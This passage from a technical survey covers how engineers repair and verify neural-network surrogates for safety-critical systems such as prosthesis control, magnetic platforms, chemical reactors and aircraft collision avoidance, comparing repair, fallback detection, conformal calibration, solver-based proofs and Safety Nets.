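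*Arachne* (2019) therefore measures both the share of misclassified inputs that a repair fixes (the repair rate) and the share of correctly classified inputs that it breaks (the break rate). *NeuRecover* (2022) tries to lower the break rate by choosing which weights to alter based on how they changed during training. Overall accuracy can stay stable even when a repair breaks some results, and *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) treats preserving individual correct results as a separate, stricter requirement.

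In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) repaired a regression network that predicts the ankle angle of a lower-leg prosthesis from sensors on the leg. In each of three experiments, the specification limited the network's output, not its error. The first capped the angle, the second capped its change from one step to the next, and the third ruled out certain combinations of ankle and thigh angle.

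Their method changes the weights of one layer. An optimisation program keeps the squared error and the weight changes small while forcing the output to meet the limit on each of 150 chosen samples. They compared it with fine-tuning on corrected samples, retraining from scratch, and REASSURE, a method that adds local patches to the network. Each cell below gives the share of violations repaired, then the share of test samples newly broken, both averaged over 50 runs.

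| Method | Angle limit | Limit on change | Forbidden combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer repair | 99%, 0.09% | 98%, 0.19% | 93%, 0.11% |
| Fine-tuning | 97%, 0.95% | 88%, 2.47% | 72%, 0.27% |
| Retraining | 98%, 0.65% | 98%, 0.28% | 76%, 0.12% |
| REASSURE | 97%, 0% | 19%, 85% | not possible |

Whether a repair helps overall depends on the violation rate before the repair, which the results do not include. For the limit on change, fine-tuning repaired 88 per cent of the violations but broke 2.47 per cent of samples, so it created more violations than it removed if fewer than about 3 per cent of samples were violations beforehand. For the one-layer repair, that threshold is about 0.2 per cent.

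The study calculates MAE between the repaired and original networks' outputs, so it measures how much the outputs changed rather than any loss of accuracy. The one-layer repair changed them by an average of 1.4 for the angle limit, 0.5 for the limit on change and 0.35 for the forbidden combinations, apparently in degrees. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the limit excludes the recorded angle.

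In principle, the same method could enforce an error tolerance. For a sample with a known true value, the output must lie between f(x) − τ(x) and f(x) + τ(x), which is a simple limit on the output. But the guarantee covers only the samples used in the repair. Majd and colleagues found few violations on other samples, and the limits on angle and change also held when one healthy volunteer walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes.

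Some methods guarantee a repair over whole regions of inputs. According to *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), existing methods of this kind work only for networks built from piecewise-linear functions. That excludes networks with the smooth softsign function, which Ducoffe describes as widely used in SCADE, a tool for developing safety-critical software. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) reports successfully repairing 98.46 per cent of regions in tests that included 36 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It suggests raising an alarm whenever an input falls in an unrepaired region.

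### Deciding when to fall back

An alarm helps only if the system has a fallback, which is often the slower method that the network was meant to replace. The system has to estimate whether the network's error exceeds the tolerance, because calculating the error would require the true value.

Altieri and colleagues prove that, for a given rate of false alarms, the best detector flags an input when its probability of a violation exceeds a fixed threshold. If that probability is the same for every input, no detector can do better than chance. Violations caused by a gust that the runway network cannot measure come close to this case, because the input contains little sign of the gust.

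Suppose the system accepts a share c of the network's predictions, and a share v of the accepted predictions violate the tolerance. If the fallback is always right, the violation rate over all inputs is c·v. A detector can reduce this to zero by rejecting everything, so developers need to report the fallback rate, 1 − c, as well as v.

A high fallback rate can itself be a failure. The runway network has no slower method to fall back on, so the system would have to switch the guidance off instead. Losing the guidance is a Minor failure, for which the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A detector that switched it off once every hundred hours would exceed that limit tenfold, even if it caught every violation.

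### An error estimate for a magnetic platform

Jha and colleagues built such a detector for their magnetic platform. E is the largest of the four ratios of error to tolerance, so all four errors are within tolerance when E is at most 1. The trusted method is a finite-element simulation, which splits the structure into thousands of small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics. One simulation takes about 14 seconds.

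The detector estimates E from four numbers. Two measure how badly the predicted movement violates the equations, and the other two measure how far the input is from the training range and from the nearest known case. A linear formula estimates log E from these numbers. Calibration then adds a margin large enough to cover the true error in 90 per cent of held-out simulations. The system accepts a prediction if the resulting estimate of E is at most 1 and the predicted movement meets the mechanical limits.

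In the conditions covered by training, all 30 test predictions were within tolerance. With a softer material and a stronger sideways force, 21 of 30 violated it. The detector rejected 28 of these 30 predictions, a fallback rate of 93 per cent, including eight of the nine that were within tolerance. One of the two it accepted was a violation. Accepting two predictions at random would have let through 1.4 violations on average, so the detector showed little ability to tell good predictions from bad.

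For a second device, a magnetic gripper, the original detector accepted no violations but rejected almost every prediction in the new conditions. Retraining on 16 new simulations made the gripper network much more accurate but did not make the detector reliable. One retrained network was within tolerance on all 30 tests in familiar conditions, but its detector accepted only 12 of those predictions. In the mildest of four new conditions, the detectors for five retrained networks each accepted one to three violations among 21 predictions.

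The fallback is also limited to simulating four of the platform's 41 magnetic settings, and the system drops any other rejected setting. Simulating all 41 would take about ten minutes. When many settings are rejected, the system has few left to choose from and may miss the best one. Beccatini and colleagues had more success in particle physics, where they used only predictions with a good enough estimated accuracy. They generated simulated collisions up to 20 times faster and kept the results accurate to about one per cent.

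### Setting the threshold with held-out errors

Conformal calibration uses errors on held-out data to set how cautious a system must be. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) applies it to the choice between a slow model (a random forest of 1,500 trees) and a fast one (a single decision tree). A small classifier called a gate selects the model for each input before either one runs. In the main tests, on 35 datasets, the models predict a neural network's accuracy from its training settings.

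The tolerance applies to the extra error from using the fast model. If the forest is wrong by 5 and the tree by 5.9, the extra error is 0.9, which is within a tolerance of 1. The method therefore doesn't limit the fast model's total error, but developers could make it do so by redefining which predictions count as acceptable.

The calibration has three steps:

1. The gate gives each of about 300 held-out inputs a score for how likely the fast model is to be acceptable.
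2. For each possible threshold, software counts the inputs that score at least that much and the violations among them. It then calculates an exact binomial upper bound on their violation rate, with 90 per cent confidence.
3. It chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is no more than the target α. If there is none, the slow model handles every input.

With α at 20 per cent, a threshold passes if 10 of the 100 inputs above it are violations, because the upper bound is 15.0 per cent. With 20 violations, the bound rises to 26.1 per cent and the threshold fails. The table gives average results for this target.

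| Tolerance | Inputs where the fast model is acceptable | Fallback rate | Violation rate when the fast model is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 76% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 74% | 55% | 14% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 34% | 12% |

Elsewhere the study gives violation rates of 6 to 9 per cent for the same settings, apparently because it counts datasets where the gate never selected the fast model as having no violations. At a tolerance of 1, a perfect gate would fall back for only 26 per cent of inputs. The real gate falls back for 55 per cent because its scores separate good inputs from bad only slightly better than chance, and calibration cannot correct that.

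Uddin and colleagues claim that the true violation rate exceeds α with a probability of at most 10 per cent. Among the combinations of dataset and tolerance where the gate used the fast model, the measured rate exceeded a 20 per cent target in 8 of 66 and a 10 per cent target in 7 of 34, or about one in five. The second figure does not disprove the claim, because a gate that never uses the fast model also counts as a success, and there were 210 combinations in all.

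The proof relies on a rule for testing thresholds in a fixed order, which requires the search to stop at the first failure. But the published algorithm continues after failures until a threshold passes, so one may pass by luck. A safer procedure would start with a strict threshold chosen in advance, lower it step by step and stop at the first failure.

The study also tested a more obvious design, which predicts the size of the extra error, adds a calibrated margin and uses the fast model if the total is within tolerance. This design missed the 20 per cent target in 57 of 102 combinations (56 per cent). The margin is large enough for 80 per cent of all inputs, but the system uses the fast model only on inputs with low estimates, and the estimator has underestimated the error for many of these. A more flexible estimator missed the target in 72 per cent of combinations.

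Jha and colleagues' detector has the same design. In the new conditions, its estimate was at least as large as the true error for 26 of 30 predictions, close to the intended 90 per cent, but one of the two predictions it accepted had an error above its tolerance. Two accepted predictions are too few to confirm the cause.

### Where conformal guarantees stop

A conformal guarantee limits the average rate of violations over inputs like those in the calibration set. Suppose it limits violations to 1 per cent of accepted predictions, and 1 per cent of accepted predictions come from foggy nights. The network could violate the tolerance on every foggy-night prediction without breaking the guarantee. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that no method can give an exact guarantee for each input without further assumptions about the data.

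Developers can calibrate each operating region separately, but each region needs enough data of its own. Showing with 90 per cent confidence that a region's violation rate is below 1 per cent takes 230 independent inputs, even with no violations.

The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, for example from summer to winter. If the change is known in advance, statisticians can give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new conditions, although errors in estimating those weights add uncertainty. Reweighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no icy runways. For such inputs, the system needs a separate check that conditions are within its operational design domain.

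## Proving that the tolerance holds on untested inputs

Conformal guarantees limit only the average rate of violations. To prove that no input in the operational design domain (ODD) violates the tolerance, engineers need to know something about how the network and the true function behave between the tested inputs.

### Covering the domain with test points

If a function has a Lipschitz constant L, its output changes by at most L·r when its input moves by a distance r. Suppose the true function f has the constant L₁ and the network f̂ has the constant L₂, and engineers have measured the error at a test point x*. At another input x within a distance r, the true value can have changed by up to L₁·r and the network's output by up to L₂·r. In the worst case these changes go in opposite directions and add to the measured error:

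|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(x*) − f(x*)| + (L₁ + L₂)·r.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, no tested error exceeds 0.06, and L₁ + L₂ is 2. The error then stays within the tolerance if r is at most 0.02, so the engineers need a test point within 0.02 of every input.

The number of test points depends mainly on how many variables the input has. Let each variable run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two inputs be the largest difference in any one variable (the maximum norm). Each test point covers a width of 0.04 in every variable, so the engineers need 25 points per variable. That makes 625 points for two variables and 25⁶, or about 244 million, for six. The runway network's input has 600 numbers, which is too many for this method.

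The number of test points also depends on how distance is measured. If the constants add up to 2 for straight-line distance instead of the maximum norm, a grid needs 62 points per variable, or about 57 billion points in six dimensions. If better training lowers the largest tested error from 0.06 to 0.02, r doubles to 0.04, and 4.8 million points are enough in the maximum norm. If the tolerance varies with the input, engineers can use its smallest value within r of each test point.

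Engineers can calculate a valid L₂ from the network's weights, although it is often much higher than necessary. L₁ is harder to find because the steepest slope between recorded values gives only a lower limit. The true function may be steeper between them.

### Certifying a copy of a controller

Alsmeier and colleagues apply this argument to their chemical reactor, where they can get the true value for any state by running the original model-predictive controller. The controller's margin allows an error of ε = 0.05 moles per litre. They require errors of at most 0.01 at the training points and use constants of 3.1531 for the controller and 3.5 for the network. The largest permitted distance to a training point is then

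δ = (0.05 − 0.01) / (3.1531 + 3.5) ≈ 0.0060.

The state consists of four concentrations, each with a permitted range of 0.4 moles per litre. A grid this fine over all four ranges would have about 20 million points. Alsmeier and colleagues kept the 6,417,883 points in the region where they estimate that the controller can always find a valid plan. Solving the controller's optimisation problem takes 20.73 milliseconds on average, so calculating all the training outputs one after another would take about 37 hours. The finished network computes each output in 0.59 milliseconds, about 35 times faster.

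Training limits the network's Lipschitz constant. After each step, software takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs and multiplies these factors together. If the product exceeds 3.5, the software scales down all the weights.

The largest error on the training points was 0.0014, so the argument guarantees an error of at most about 0.041. That is 48 times the largest error in the closed-loop simulations. The guarantee is loose because it allows for the controller and the network changing in opposite directions, each at its maximum rate, whereas a network that copies the controller well rises and falls with it.

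The controller's constant is the weakest part of the proof. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from slopes at 10,000 states, and the slope may be steeper elsewhere. Because training went better than required, the error bound would still hold if the true constant were as high as about 4.6, which is 45 per cent above the estimate.

The controller's output may also jump where different constraints start to limit the plan. Each state therefore needs a nearby training point in the same smooth region, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that close spacing alone does not ensure this. Their simulations suggest that the condition holds along the simulated paths but cannot prove that it holds for every state.

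The drone has only two state variables but needed 1,231,052 training points. Its controller and network have much larger constants, 20 and 25, and the permitted training error of 2 newtons uses up two thirds of the 3-newton tolerance.

### Searching for a counterexample

A solver can check the tolerance using the network's formula instead of test points. Engineers describe the network, the permitted inputs and a violation as a set of equations and inequalities, and the solver searches for values that satisfy them all. Any solution gives a counterexample, a specific input that violates the tolerance. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the tolerance holds for every permitted input. If it runs out of time before doing either, the tolerance is neither proved nor disproved.

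Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, shows how to encode a network with ReLU neurons. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum h of its inputs and outputs z = max(0, h). Suppose h must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u·s, z ≤ h − l·(1 − s).

These conditions force z to be zero when s = 0 and to equal h when s = 1. Everything except the switches is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can handle.

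The last condition is that the prediction violates the tolerance, meaning f̂(x) > f(x) + τ(x) or f̂(x) < f(x) − τ(x). This condition contains the true function f, so the solver needs a formula for f or bounds on its value at every input, and recorded flights provide neither.

#### An Airbus stress model

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024), an early industrial case, checks a different property that doesn't require a formula. The network replaces a slow structural simulation. It predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft from 216 loads and has two hidden layers of 165 neurons each.

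The property is local stability, which requires that each predicted stress change by at most 5 per cent when each load varies by up to 5 per cent around a test point. Stresses of 10 or less on the network's normalised scale may instead change by up to 1. Experts in aircraft structures helped set these limits.

Ducoffe and colleagues ran three checks on 1,000 test points, starting with the fastest. The first is an attack, which follows the slope of the network's output to look for a counterexample. The second is bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it to get outer limits on every output. If those limits satisfy the property, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The third is an exact solver, which handles the remaining points.

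| Result | After 2 passes through the training data | After 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack finds a counterexample | 442 points | 448 points |
| Bound propagation proves stability | 554 points | 529 points |
| Exact solver proves stability | 4 points | 23 points |
| Time for all three checks | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

Longer training did not make the network more stable, but it did make the proofs slower.

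A network can be stable but inaccurate, for example if it predicts the same stress for every input. To prove that an error tolerance holds around a test point, engineers would have to add the error at that point, the largest change in the network's output around it and the largest change in the simulation's output around it, then show that the sum is within the tolerance. The Airbus check limits only the change in the network's output, and only near the 1,000 points.

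Some of the failures may also occur because the limits are too tight. Suppose one load adds 100 to a stress and another subtracts 80, leaving 20. If the first load rises and the second falls by 5 per cent each, the true stress rises to 29, but the property permits a change of only 1, so even a perfect copy of the simulation would fail. The permitted change also drops from 1 to 0.5 as the stress passes 10, and most of the counterexamples were above that value. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits.

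#### Comparing a network with a known function

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) prove that a network's error stays within the tolerance when the network approximates a known function, such as a vehicle's equations of motion. They divide the input domain into boxes and replace the function in each box with a linear approximation and a limit on how far the function can depart from it, so the solver handles only linear expressions.

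For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, the tangent at 0.5 is up to 0.25 too low. This is more than the tolerance, so the software splits the interval in two. In the left half, the tangent at 0.25 is at most 0.0625 too low.

The solver now assumes only that the true value lies somewhere between the tangent and 0.0625 above it. Suppose the network outputs 0.01 at x = 0.25. The solver reports a counterexample because the true value could be as high as 0.125. The software then calculates the actual value, 0.0625, and finds an error of only 0.0525, so it discards the spurious counterexample and splits the interval again. If the actual error had been above 0.1, the software would have reported a real violation.

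This method works for functions with up to seven input variables. It suits per-input tolerances because engineers can choose a different error limit for each box and each output. They need linear upper and lower bounds on f in every box, but not an exact formula for f.

Training on a real counterexample can also improve the network. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), a solver proved that a network's loss stayed below 0.30 everywhere but found a counterexample to a limit of 0.27. After the network was trained further with the counterexample included, the solver proved the 0.27 limit and then a limit of 0.243.

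#### Using an equation instead of a formula

Sometimes engineers know an equation that the true function satisfies but cannot write down the equation's solution. Suppose a quantity y decays according to y′ = −y from a known starting value, and a network's prediction ŷ starts at that value. If |ŷ′ + ŷ| is at most 0.01 at every moment, the prediction's error never exceeds 0.01, because the decay keeps earlier errors from accumulating.

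*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) develops algorithms of this kind for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space and time. The algorithms verify that a network is within a chosen distance of the unknown solution. This distance is an error norm over the domain, so an engineer must check that it limits the error at each point and not just on average. The certificate in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) requires only the predicted solution, so engineers could use it on a supplier's model even if the network's weights are secret.

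Tighter tolerances take more training. *Learn and Verify* (2026) tested networks on the logistic equation, which describes growth towards a limit. After 100 passes through the training data, the software verified 70 per cent of the three-layer networks at a tolerance setting of 1/16 but only 45 per cent at 1/32. After 300 passes, it verified at least 98 per cent at both settings.

#### Size, rounding and worst cases

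Exact solvers are still slow for large networks because each additional neuron can add a switch. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that engineers typically use them only after training, on networks of moderate size and with linear constraints.

The worst-case error that a solver finds can be far larger than the average error. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that networks that plan electricity generation may have average gaps under 1 per cent but worst-case gaps over 100 per cent. The paper describes such worst-case results as too pessimistic for deciding whether to adopt a network. A solver gives an input that will never occur the same importance as a common one, so a realistic ODD matters even more for a proof than for a test.

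Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) analyzes the program with its rounding included. In one benchmark, a regression task, networks learn a polynomial from 100 points, and the verifier checks whether the error can exceed ε within a small interval.

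### Safety Nets

If the domain is a finite grid, engineers can check the network's output for every input and correct any that are wrong. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used this approach for aircraft collision avoidance.

The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems scores each advisory, such as "climb" or "do not descend", in a large table and issues the one with the highest score. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained regression networks to predict the scores for two simplified systems. For the vertical system, this reduced storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB, partly because they left out the other aircraft's vertical speed. The networks' highest-scoring advisory matched the table's 94.9 per cent of the time.

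Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, remove the remaining mismatches in three steps:

1. They train the networks on every input in the table, with no separate test set, because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. They run the networks on every grid input and store the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong.
3. In flight, the software looks for the input among the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none.

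| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid inputs | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table on every grid input, however inaccurate the networks are, because a less accurate network only requires storing more corrections.

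Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that ACAS X would need, which gives reductions of about 860 and 18 times. But that figure is for the real system, while the Safety Nets cover simplified versions with far fewer states and store only the best advisory, not the scores. A plain table with one byte per grid input would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, each smaller than the corresponding Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They present the work as a demonstration of the method and do not claim the sizes would apply to a certified system.

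#### Between the grid points

Real encounters almost never fall exactly on the grid, so the software moves each input to the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings to the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so the software may use a bearing that is wrong by up to 4.5 degrees. The advisory is then correct for a slightly different encounter from the real one. The original system interpolates the scores in its tables between grid points, so the two systems may give different advisories for the same encounter even though they agree at every grid point.

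An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, was checked between the tested inputs as well as at them. Its developers divided a smaller version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check that every advisory the network could give inside a box was consistent with the table. Where they could not confirm this, the system used the table for the whole box. Christensen and colleagues leave such a check of their own system to future work.

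#### Adapting the idea to a numerical tolerance

Unlike an advisory, which is either right or wrong, a regression model's output can be close enough to the true value. Engineers would store the true value at every grid point where the model's error exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be lower than the tolerance to allow for changes in the error between grid points.

Suppose again that the tolerance is 0.1 and no input is more than 0.02 from a grid point, and let both Lipschitz constants be 1. If the software runs the network on the actual input, the error can grow by up to 0.04 between grid points, so engineers must store a correction wherever the grid error exceeds 0.06. If the software moves each input to the nearest grid point first, only the true value changes, by at most 0.02, and the threshold rises to 0.08. This needs fewer corrections, but the output then jumps at the boundaries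 between cells, which can disturb a controller. Where the software returns a stored value, the error is at most 0.02 in both designs.

The corrections make the covering argument more practical, because one bad test point no longer invalidates the proof. They do not reduce the number of points to check. If the error exceeded the threshold at 2 per cent of 244 million points, the software would have to store about 4.9 million values.

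### What each method assumes

| Method | What engineers must know about the true function | What the proof covers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering with test points | Its value at every test point and a limit on how fast it changes | Every input close enough to a test point | Number of input variables |
| Solver with linear limits | Upper and lower limits in every box | Every input in the boxes | Size of the network and number of boxes |
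| Checking an equation | An equation it satisfies and how far a mismatch can move the solution | The domain of the equation | A separate analysis for each type of equation |
| Safety Net | Its value at every grid point | The grid points only | Number of grid points |

All four methods also assume that the reference is right. If a network is within 0.1 of a simulation that can be wrong by 0.5, the network's prediction can be wrong by 0.6. None of the methods applies directly to the runway network, whose only reference is recorded flights.

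A proof also cannot correct a badly chosen tolerance. A wider tolerance is easier to prove, which creates an incentive to choose a loose one. In the six-dimensional example, raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the number of test points from 244 million to about 262,000, but the larger errors it allows are as dangerous as before.

Whether a tolerance is safe depends on how the rest of the system responds to the errors. For collision avoidance, Julian and Kochenderfer calculated every position the two aircraft could reach under the networks' advisories, within set limits on how the aircraft accelerate and turn. They proved that no near mid-air collision was possible within those limits, even though the networks did not always agree with the table.

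Engineers can test a numerical tolerance in a similar way. Mathiesen and colleagues treat the network's error as a disturbance of up to ε at every step, so engineers can analyze whether the whole system stays safe under any such disturbance. The analysis for the runway guidance would have to include how pilots respond to the display. Without that analysis, even a complete proof would show only that the network meets a tolerance far wider than the runway.
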